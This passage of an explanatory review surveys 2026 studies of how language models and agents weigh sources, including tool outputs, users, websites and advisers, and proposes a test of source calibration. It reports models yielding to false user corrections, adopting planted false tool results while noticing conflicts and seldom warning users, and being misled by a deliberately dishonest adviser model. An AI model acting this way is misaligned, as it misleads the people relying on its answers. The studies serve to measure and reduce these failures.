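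Researchers then showed the models ten past predictions each from a human and an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the more accurate one in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half. Although the models said they trusted people more, they bet on the algorithm more often than on the human, including about 70% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance.

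In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated this with six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average ratings for humans and algorithms were now almost equal, and all six models rated the algorithm higher in most individual comparisons. They were also much better than the earlier models at betting on whichever predictor had the better record. They still slightly preferred to bet on algorithms, but this could have been due to chance.

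The user is also a source. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models tend to give more weight to claims attributed to a document than to claims attributed to the user. If the woman says her pharmacist told her to use condoms, the agent might give that advice less weight than the same advice on a web page.

### What is a dog's opinion worth?

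The experiments above mostly compare one source with another. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a single source shifts a model's answers and whether that is the right amount. The researchers gave three small reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions and added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)," or attributed the opinion to a friend or a professor. They ran each question hundreds of times to estimate how the hint changed the probability of each answer.

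A professor's opinion influenced the models most, but a dog's influenced them about as much as a friend's. In two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, saying that a dog favored an answer typically multiplied the odds of that answer by at least seven.

For these two models, the researchers also stated how accurate the source was. If a source names the right answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, it names any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the named answer by

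3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy the source is only guessing, so its hint should not change the odds of the named answer. At 95% the hint should multiply those odds by 57, and at 5% it should divide them by about 6. The multiplier should therefore be 361 times as large at 95% as at 5%, but it was about 4 times as large in Qwen and 1.5 times as large in Gemma. Both models moved toward the named answer even when the source was only guessing, and even when the prompt said it was never right.

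They also moved slightly toward an answer that the prompt attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". In another test, the researchers put the hint in what looked like a retrieved web page and added a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better. Both could move away from an answer, and did so when a professor said that it was not (C). But they failed to infer that the answer was not (C) when a source that is never right picked (C).

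## Do agents check the evidence or go by how it looks?

The hints attributed to dogs and professors came with no evidence, so the models could judge only the source. Many real sources include evidence. A web page on amoxicillin and the pill might report how many women a study followed and how precise its result was, and a careful reader could check whether those figures fit together. Sperber and colleagues would call this kind of checking vigilance about content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models do it.

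### A dissenter with impossible figures

Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, put six models into simulated workplace chats about venture capital, marketing and public health. In the venture capital chats, an investment team wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior colleague, a bank, one of the company's customers and an in-house analyst each give an estimate. The senior colleague then asks the model for its best estimate. The researchers ran over a million trials and varied which sources agreed. The trials in which the analyst disagreed with the other three are the most informative.

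They also varied how the analyst presented the estimate. In the simplest version, the analyst gave only a number. In others, the analyst described a sensible method, such as analyzing 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, and added valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In the rest, the analyst described a technical method that didn't suit the task.

One valid message put customer retention at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty from sampling) of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gave the interval as 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the margin should be about 1.7 points either way, so this interval was more than 50 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

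The other two flaws were harder to spot. In public health, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between a forecast based on wastewater and the clinical data, when measurement error should limit it to about 0.75. In marketing, the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance) of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares the actual split with all the others can't give a p-value below about 0.0003.

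Pradhan and Goley measured how much a model relied on the analyst with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one trial, the others' estimates were 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%, while the analyst's was 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but gave the analyst significant weight anyway and settled on 52% to 55%. An estimate of 55% gives

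(55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.82

and 52% gives 0.91. A high score isn't a mistake in itself, because an analysis of 2,400 accounts may well be better evidence than a colleague's impression. But the score should fall when the analyst's figures can't be right.

### Spotting the flaw and using the figures anyway

Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the statistics. All six models criticized every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only the reviews that identified the actual flaw. In venture capital, every model did so at least 95% of the time. In public health, five models did so 75% to 97% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 20%. No model found the marketing flaw more than 23% of the time, which may be partly because the analyst never said what kind of test had produced the p-value.

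In the chats, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to a description of the method made the models rely on the analyst more. Adding impossible statistics instead produced an increase about 74% as large.

This average combines fields that differ greatly. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, across all patterns of agreement. If the sources had equal influence, each would have 25%.

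| Model | Venture capital: no figures | Valid | Impossible | Public health: no figures | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
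| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In venture capital, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for impossible figures. Arguably they should have trusted this analyst less than one who gave no figures, because someone who reports an impossible interval may have made other mistakes. In public health, all six models gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was impossible (0.97) than when it was valid (0.71). The higher figure looks better to anyone who doesn't consider whether it is possible. Yet five of these models usually identified the problem when they reviewed the message alone, so public health provides the best evidence that models have the skill to spot flawed evidence but don't use it. The marketing results are weaker evidence of this, because the models mostly couldn't find that flaw at all.

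Precise numbers might simply have pulled the models' estimates toward them. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the lone analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible figures, and 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst gave a bare number.

A technical-sounding method that didn't suit the task hardly raised the models' reliance on the analyst above the level for a bare number. But the models paid little attention to possible bias. Hints about conflicts of interest, such as that the analyst had originally brought the company to the team, changed the index by an average of only 0.018, while adding a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445.

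Another model read the reasoning of five of the models (GPT-5.4's wasn't available). In venture capital, these five questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, and they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those trials. In the other two fields, they questioned the figures in at most about 6% of trials and usually endorsed the analyst anyway. Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting" and then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst.

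### Asking models to verify

Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions that might fix this, again with the analyst as the only dissenter. One told the models to evaluate all sources critically, and it made little difference. Another told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, which lowered their reliance on impossible figures but also on valid ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the index fell by 0.15 with impossible figures and by 0.17 with valid ones.

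The third instruction was a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. Developers could rarely write such a specific checklist, because they would have to know the errors in advance.

| Model | Impossible figures: no instruction | Checklist | Valid figures: no instruction | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
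| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

With the checklist, the gap between the models' reliance on valid and impossible figures widened in all six models, so the checklist improved their sensitivity (how well they tell good evidence from bad) as well as changing their bias (how ready they are to trust in general). GPT-5.4's reliance on valid figures fell by only 0.04, but Opus and Sonnet relied much less on sound evidence. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that such prompts produce blanket skepticism describes Sonnet's response to the second instruction well, but it is too harsh on the checklist.

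### Looking inside the models

As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Researchers can look for information in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. Pradhan and Goley averaged the numbers for chats with valid statistics, did the same for chats with impossible ones, and checked which average a new chat was closer to. They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognizing particular words.

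They did this with Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, whose internal numbers are open to researchers. If you pick one chat of each kind at random, a useless probe ranks the two correctly half the time. A probe for whether the method suited the task ranked them correctly 83% of the time in Qwen and 92% in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible did so only 52% and 56% of the time. When the models saw only the analyst's message, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics much better, although for some pairs of fields they ranked the two in reverse.

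This fits the models' behavior, but it doesn't prove that they failed to register the impossible figures. A probe trained and tested on venture capital chats separated the two kinds of chat in OLMo almost perfectly. OLMo therefore kept some trace of the odd interval, though the probe may only have picked up its extra decimal places. The researchers couldn't find a signal for impossible numbers that worked across fields.

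A probe also can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, then restored it one layer at a time to see when the original estimate returned. These words strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone, but hardly affected it when most sources agreed with the analyst. Restoring them had nearly the same effect at each layer whether the statistics were valid or impossible. But the researchers made the models skip their reasoning for this test, so the test doesn't explain why a model that has written "something seems off" still follows the analyst.

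### Copying a specialist tool

An agent often can't inspect the evidence behind a tool's output. For example, a trained classifier may return only a label and a confidence score. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a classifier that uses the links between items as well as the items themselves. The task was to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects, and the links were citations between papers.

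Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the kind of paper. In 83% of cases, it made a single tool call and didn't request an available score that its instructions described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong.

Larger models copied more. Agreement with the network averaged 60% for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. An even smaller version could hardly use the tool. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more, but nearly all of the increase came between the 1.5 and 3 billion versions, both small models from the same family. The instructions also told the models to consult tools before answering, so the experiment mainly shows what they did with the output once they had it.

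### When should an agent defer?

Copying a tool's answers can be the best policy. Suppose an agent has a drug-interaction checker, and on 100 questions the checker is right 90 times and the agent, working without it, is right 70 times. Both are right on 65 questions, only the checker on 25, only the agent on 5, and neither on 5. An agent that always copies the checker gets 90 right. If it overrules the checker on a random half of their disagreements, it gains about 2.5 right answers and loses about 12.5, which leaves it with about 80.

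Overruling the checker helps only if the agent can tell where the checker is likely to be wrong. If the agent correctly overruled it on four of those five questions and wrongly on two of the 25, it would get 92 right. How often an agent agrees with a tool is therefore a poor measure of its judgment, and it matters much more whether the agent disagrees when the tool is wrong.

By this standard, the Qwen agents' copying looks fairly sensible. Wang and Vemuri grouped the papers by how many of each paper's linked papers were on the same subject as it.

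| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent alone | Network alone | Agent with network | Best answer in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 93% |

The network was right more often than the unaided agent in every group. Two models that copied less, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network 53% and 60% of the time. They were right 32% and 36% of the time, while the network was right 49% of the time on the same papers, so they would have done better by always copying it.

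The last column counts a paper as correct if any of three agents got it right: one with the network, one without tools, and one that could look up the subjects of linked papers. Wang and Vemuri treat the gap between this column and the agent's score as the accuracy lost by deferring. But the agent with the network couldn't look up linked papers, so it didn't have all of these answers to choose from. The column also counts lucky guesses. When the researchers tried to predict the best answer from information available at the time, including the network's confidence, they recovered only about a sixth to a third of the average gap. The agents can fairly be blamed for not checking the warning score, but we don't know how much checking would have helped.

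### When the tool returns something false

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the output of tools to see whether agents would accept them. They tested 14 models with web search, a second AI that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. When search results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models adopted it 68% of the time. They adopted false claims from the second AI's summaries 40% of the time and wrong results from the code program 36% of the time.

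Deferring to search is often right, because a model's memory may be out of date. So the researchers also analysed separately the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. False results still replaced the right answer 56% of the time with search, 27% with summaries and 34% with code. Outdated memory can't explain all of these errors. Without the tool, every model correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several named a monkey called Albert II.

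Larger models generally adopted fewer false results in this study, contrary to the trend in Wang and Vemuri's experiment. But in a smaller test with 90 questions, four leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the plausible false answers from search. *ToolGate (2026)* studied agents that use tools to interpret images and found that a wrong output overturned a correct answer in only 13.9% of 309 cases. How often agents adopt false results evidently depends a lot on the tool and the task.

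An agent that resists false results may be ignoring their source rather than checking the evidence. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. When the finding came from an image-analysis tool, Haiku 4.5 gave up a correct answer in 83% of cases, while Opus 5 did so in only 1 of 13. However, Opus 5 mostly ignored the tool, giving the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. It got only 72% of the images right by itself, so true findings could have helped it.

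Opus 5 also gave up its correct answer much more often when the researchers attributed the same false finding to a radiologist, doing so in 10 of the 13 cases. The study had only 20 images, however, and the radiologist's finding appeared as ordinary prose in the conversation while the tool's appeared as structured data, so the format may have mattered as well as the source.

The way information arrived had the opposite effect on arithmetic. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted wrong results 40% of the time when they had called the code program themselves, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same output. Trusting a program over mental arithmetic is usually reasonable, since real programs seldom miscalculate, but it is less reasonable when the result has the wrong sign or the model has already worked out the right answer.

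### Noticing an error without correcting it

Like the models that doubted the analyst's interval, these agents often noticed a problem but didn't act on it, and sometimes they worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false result, they had noted some conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time and mentioned the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

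Yang and colleagues had more success than Pradhan and Goley with an instruction to verify. When they told models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, the models adopted false code results 30% of the time, down from 40%, and were no less accurate when the results were true. For false search results, the rate fell only from 75% to 70%. Their instruction told the models to look for new evidence, whereas Pradhan and Goley's models had to judge the figures they already had. But every tool call in Yang and colleagues' experiment returned altered results, which limited how much further calls could help.

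Agents can recover from a faulty tool result if later results are accurate. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs by three models, replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, and let the agents continue with tools that worked correctly. The agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of runs, though in 54.8% they never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when results were missing or irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when results were false but well written.

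If an agent keeps getting false results, it can do worse than it would with no evidence. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions that required facts from several pages and scored how closely its answers matched the right ones, out of 100. The model scored 44.8 with good search results, 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence and 4.7 when it returned passages from the wrong pages. Rejecting the bad results could therefore have raised its score only to about 22, because its own knowledge was poor.

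Some agents trust their tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. In every combination of model and test they analyzed, at least 15% of the wrong answers occurred when the code had given the right result but the model stuck with its own reasoning. In one case, the code correctly returned 17 and the model answered 18. Telling such a model to be more suspicious of its tools would probably make it less accurate.

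## How can one test whether trust matches reliability?

Agents accept false results from some tools and overrule true results from others. If a test counts only one of these mistakes, an agent can get a perfect score by believing everything or by believing nothing. A test should therefore measure source calibration, the match between how much an agent relies on each source and how reliable that source is. To do this, researchers have to know how often each source is right. Total variation distance, the inversion test and the reliance index describe how agents choose or weigh sources, but none compares an agent's trust with a source's accuracy.

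### Why an average misleads

Suppose an agent gets the same number of reports from two websites, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. It gives every report a 70% chance of being true. Its average trust matches the 70% of reports that are true. The agent would also pass the usual test of confidence, which checks whether about 70% of the claims it is 70% sure of turn out to be true. Yet it can't tell which site is more reliable.

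Squared error shows the problem. For each report, take the agent's probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the report is true, 0 if it is false) and square the result. If a source is right with probability r and the agent's trust in it is q, the expected squared error is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The term r(1 − r) is unavoidable for an agent that knows only how reliable the source is. The term (q − r)² is the penalty for trusting the source too much or too little. An agent that trusts both sites 70% has an error of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 for the good site and 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 for the bad one, an average of 0.21.

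| Trust in the 90% site | Trust in the 50% site | Average trust | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.33 |

The agent in the last row has the two sites backwards, and its average trust is still 70%. The best possible error is 0.17.

The seemingly small difference between 0.17 and 0.21 can change what an agent does. If acting on a false report does four times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, an agent should act only when it is more than 80% sure the report is true. The agent with 70% trust in everything would never act, so it would gain nothing from the good site.

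An agent's average score across tools can also look acceptable even if the agent trusts one of them far too much. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents severely overconfident, while tools that run code could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It measures sensitivity, or how well someone tells good reports from bad ones, separately from bias, or a general tendency to accept or reject them. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to seven models whose users disagreed with them.

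The questions covered law, health, business, computer science, science and mathematics. The researchers kept only those that a model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong, so the model should have given in only in the second case. Some users simply disagreed, while others claimed expertise, repeated themselves, or cited a textbook without saying what was in it.

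This gives two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often the model accepted a true correction. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The measures are

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the model gives in equally often whether the user is right or wrong. A negative bias means it gives in easily, and a positive one means it is reluctant. When users cited a textbook, the results were:

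| Model | Accepted a true correction (H) | Accepted a false one (F) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 69.7% | 14.0% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66.7% | 14.0% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.5% | 80.7% | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 86.4% | 78.0% | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.7% | 97.3% | −0.5 | −1.7 |

For GPT-6 Luna Pro, z(0.697) is 0.52 and z(0.140) is −1.08. Its sensitivity is the difference, 1.60, and its criterion is half the sum with the sign reversed, 0.28. DeepSeek accepted false corrections at least as readily as true ones, and its sensitivity is slightly below zero, which could be due to chance. A test of openness to correction would still rank it above GPT-6 Luna Pro, because it accepted more of the true corrections.

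The textbooks were real when the user was right (*Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, for example) and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real books could have used them as a clue. But DeepSeek and all three Ministral models were worse at telling right users from wrong ones when users cited a book than when they merely disagreed.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that survived a second check. When users claimed expertise, this cut GPT-6 Luna's false alarms from 6.7% to 0.7%, but it also cut the share of true corrections the model accepted from 60.8% to 31.9%. The model's bias rose from 0.6 to 1.4 while its sensitivity barely changed, so the instruction made it less likely to change its answers but not clearly better at telling true corrections from false ones.

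Some of the apparent sensitivity in these scores could reflect the model's own doubt and not anything about the user, because the questions it got wrong were probably harder for it and it may have held those answers less firmly. The scores also depend on an AI judge, which helped classify about 70% of the replies. Three people coded 100 of the replies that the judge had decided alone and mostly agreed with one another about which were concessions, but that doesn't show that the judge was right.

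Giving in on an answer also didn't predict giving in on an action. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Llama 3.3 70B had abandoned correct answers at least 96% of the time under every kind of pressure, but it never changed an address without verification. Following a clear rule based on an official verification result is much easier than judging who is right.

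### Do models move more for better publishers?

Users in that experiment had no track record. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 real news sites whose reliability other researchers had scored by combining several sets of ratings. They chose popular and obscure sites, with reliable and unreliable examples of each.

Each of 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, first gave a numerical answer to a question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told the model that one of the sites had given a particular answer and asked it to answer again. The site's answer was either the correct number or a third, half, twice or three times that number. There were nearly 670,000 trials.

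Ashkinaze and colleagues scored two things. Source discernment is the rank correlation between how far a model moved and how reliable the site was. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between how far it moved and the improvement on offer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |site's answer − truth|

Suppose the truth is 40% and the model's first estimate is 60%. If the site's figure is 80%, the improvement from adopting it is 20 − 40 = −20 points, so the model should keep its estimate. If the site's figure is 40%, the improvement is 20 points, so the model should move toward that figure.

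Source discernment was only 0.02 to 0.06. Between two sites on the same question, models moved further for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time. They responded about twice as strongly to popularity as to reliability, though the correlation with popularity was only 0.07. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models generally had higher truth discernment but not higher source discernment, which was lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o.

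To find out why, the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they were partly accurate. How much the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the outside scores. The models therefore rated many sites inaccurately and only partly followed their own ratings when revising their answers.

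The low scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials, and the comparison of two sites counts a tie as half a win, which pulls the result toward 50%. The researchers also varied accuracy independently of reliability, so the more reliable sites were wrong in the experiment about as often as the less reliable ones, and a model that ignored the sites' names lost no accuracy. The experiment therefore tests whether a model follows the rule that it should shift its answer more for a more reliable source. The rule is sensible, and most of the 299 American chatbot users the researchers surveyed agreed with it, but the experiment can't show how much accuracy a model loses by breaking it.

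An overall score for a news site also hides differences between subjects. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has large-scale ratings by source and type of claim.

### Learning from a track record

Researchers can avoid relying on outside ratings by showing models each source's track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village called Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the state of the river each week. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, saw a 20-week log of every forecast and the river's actual state. One man had been right 18 times and the other 10, the same 90% and 50% as the two websites above.

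When asked whom they would consult, the models chose the better forecaster in 96% to 100% of trials. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could identify the most reliable of four peers over 90% of the time by looking at the peers' past answers to exam questions. On a harder set of questions, small models identified the most reliable peer only 40% to 52.5% of the time, still above the 25% expected by chance.

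Picking the better source is easier than knowing how much better it is. Guan also asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a new forecast was to be true, given which man had made it. A forecast with even odds beforehand should get about 90 if it came from the better forecaster and 50 if it came from the other, a gap of 40 points. The actual gap was 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama. These figures are only a rough guide, because some forecasts may have seemed likely or unlikely from the log alone, which changes the ideal gap. Still, models that nearly always consulted the same man differed widely in how much they trusted him.

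The main experiment tested how far this trust extends. The models rated explanations of other events in the village, such as the claim that a summer fever started in the goat pens or that spirits of the burial ground sent it. Five models rated the natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them. For the spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. The forecasters' records hardly affected Llama's ratings of either kind.

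Guan's design includes no true answer about the fever, so none of these responses counts as an error. But it looks questionable that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 favored the better river forecaster about as much on fevers and cracked walls as on the river. Forecasting a river well is weak evidence of knowing about goats. Because reliability varies by subject, a test of source calibration has to check trust in each subject separately.

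### Advice that can help or harm

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, judged trust by its results. They gave agents tasks with one best outcome: find a safe download among websites that carry viruses, pick the best of four listings when one is a scam, or choose the one code change that fixes a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the solution and sent advice at each step. The advice was meant either to help or to mislead, and the agent wasn't told which.

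The October 2026 version of the paper tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average they solved 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with an honest adviser and 31% with a dishonest one. At these rates, an agent gains from having an adviser only if more than about two thirds of advisers are honest.

The models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that dishonest advisers recommended −0.47 on average, and those that honest advisers recommended 0.54. They went wrong mostly by not applying this judgment, as did the models that spotted an analyst's impossible figures and used them anyway.

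Robinson and colleagues therefore built what they call a vigilance harness, software that asks the model three separate questions: what action the adviser wants, how the model rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and what the model would do with no advice. The software raises or lowers the adviser's trust score according to the rating. It follows the advice over the model's own choice only if that score exceeds the model's usual success rate.

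With a dishonest adviser, the harness raised the success rate from 31% to 67%. With an honest one, it lowered the rate from 91% to 74%. If half of all advisers were honest, the results would be:

| How the agent treats advice | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Takes advice as usual | 61% |
| Uses the harness | 70% |
| Has no adviser | 71% |
| Follows only honest advisers | 81% |

The harness protects agents well but leaves them about where they would be with no adviser. This is partly because trust starts at 0.5, and a single piece of advice with a perfect rating raises it only to 0.75. In a task with one decision, a model that succeeds 80% of the time alone would ignore even perfectly rated advice. With more rounds, the harness could gather more evidence about each adviser.

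The study has only 4 web tasks, 10 sets of listings and 10 pieces of code, so a single web task changes the web score by 25 percentage points. Its advisers also always help or always mislead, whereas most real sources are right some of the time and an agent has to work out how often.

### Is another check worth its price?

In all of these tests, an agent either can make another check without penalty or cannot make one. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave checking a cost. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help or take over. Each scenario states the costs and the rules that determine the partner's performance, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. They scored models by regret, the extra expected cost of a choice compared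 with the best one.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%. Many of them bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. More than half of the needless tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed the best next decision.

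Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but were biased toward caution. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that tied pay to performance after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. A test that only checked whether their choices changed would not have detected this bias.

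Chu and Huang come closest to a full test of source calibration. But the prompt gave the models the relevant probabilities, and the models had no tools, so the test measures planning more than the ability to judge real sources.

| Test | How reliable the source is | Decisions | What counts as correct | Price of another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basta and colleagues | Right or wrong by design | Up to 5 replies | Answer key, with an AI judge for unclear replies | No checks available |
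| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Outside ratings of real sites | 1 | Moving more for better sites and truer claims | No checks available |
| Guan | 90% or 50%, invented people | 1 | No answer for the village events | No checks available |
| Robinson and colleagues | Always helpful or always harmful | 1, or several on the web | One best outcome | None, but a limit on moves on the web |
| Chu and Huang | Set by stated rules, invented partners | 3 | Lowest expected cost | Stated in each scenario |

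### A fuller test

A fuller test would use sources of known reliability, let the agent choose its tools freely, charge for each call and vary the stakes. Researchers could start with questions whose answers a program can check, so they wouldn't need an AI judge. They would then build sources and set each one's accuracy by subject. One site might be right on 90% of medical questions and 50% of financial ones, and another the reverse. An agent that trusted each site equally on both subjects would do badly.

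The researchers should swap famous and unfamiliar names among these sources to separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of its track record. Some sites should copy others, so that an agent that judges a claim by how many pages repeat it makes mistakes. Invented sites can't show whether an agent knows which real sources are reliable, so a second part of the test should use real sites and databases, after the researchers have checked how often each one correctly answers the kinds of questions in the test.

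The agent would choose freely among its memory, a web search that costs 1 and a database that costs 6. It could make several calls, stop or decline to answer. In some trials, both tools should return the same records in the same format. If the agent still chose the more expensive database, accuracy couldn't explain its preference.

Each question would come with a value for a right answer, V, and a loss for a wrong one, L. In the earlier example of a web search and a database, suppose the agent may make one call and V is 10. When L is 0, choosing the database has a regret of 2.2, and when L is 90, choosing search has a regret of 23. Over these two questions, an agent that always searched would average a regret of 11.5, and one that always used the database would average 1.1. To have no regret, an agent would have to take the stakes into account, choosing search when L is 0 and the database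 when L is 90.

Varying the stakes also shows how much an agent trusts each tool without having to ask the agent, which is useful because models' stated and actual preferences often differ. In the example, an agent should switch to the database once V + L passes about 18. An agent that switches only at 50 is acting as if the database were 10 points more accurate instead of 28, since 10% of 50 is the database's extra cost of 5.

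The agent should also state how likely each report is to be true, so that researchers can calculate the squared error of its estimates for each source and subject. They could calculate its sensitivity and bias from which true and false reports it accepted. Researchers couldn't explain a failure from regret alone, since an agent could judge its sources well and still buy too many checks.

Researchers should compare the results with those of simple alternatives, such as an agent that believes every report or, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one whose tools return nothing. To measure an acceptance rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, they need roughly 320 reports for each source and subject. In some runs they should tell the agent whether it was right, and in others they should not, because agents often never find out.

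A test like this still couldn't include the woman's question about amoxicillin and her pill, because experts dispute the answer and nobody can set an exact reliability for the FDA's label or the CDC's table on it. Researchers could test similar questions by using medical disputes that later studies settled and giving the agent only documents from before those studies. They would have to choose disputes that were settled after the model was trained, because otherwise it might have learned the answer in training.

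## What makes agents choose and trust better?

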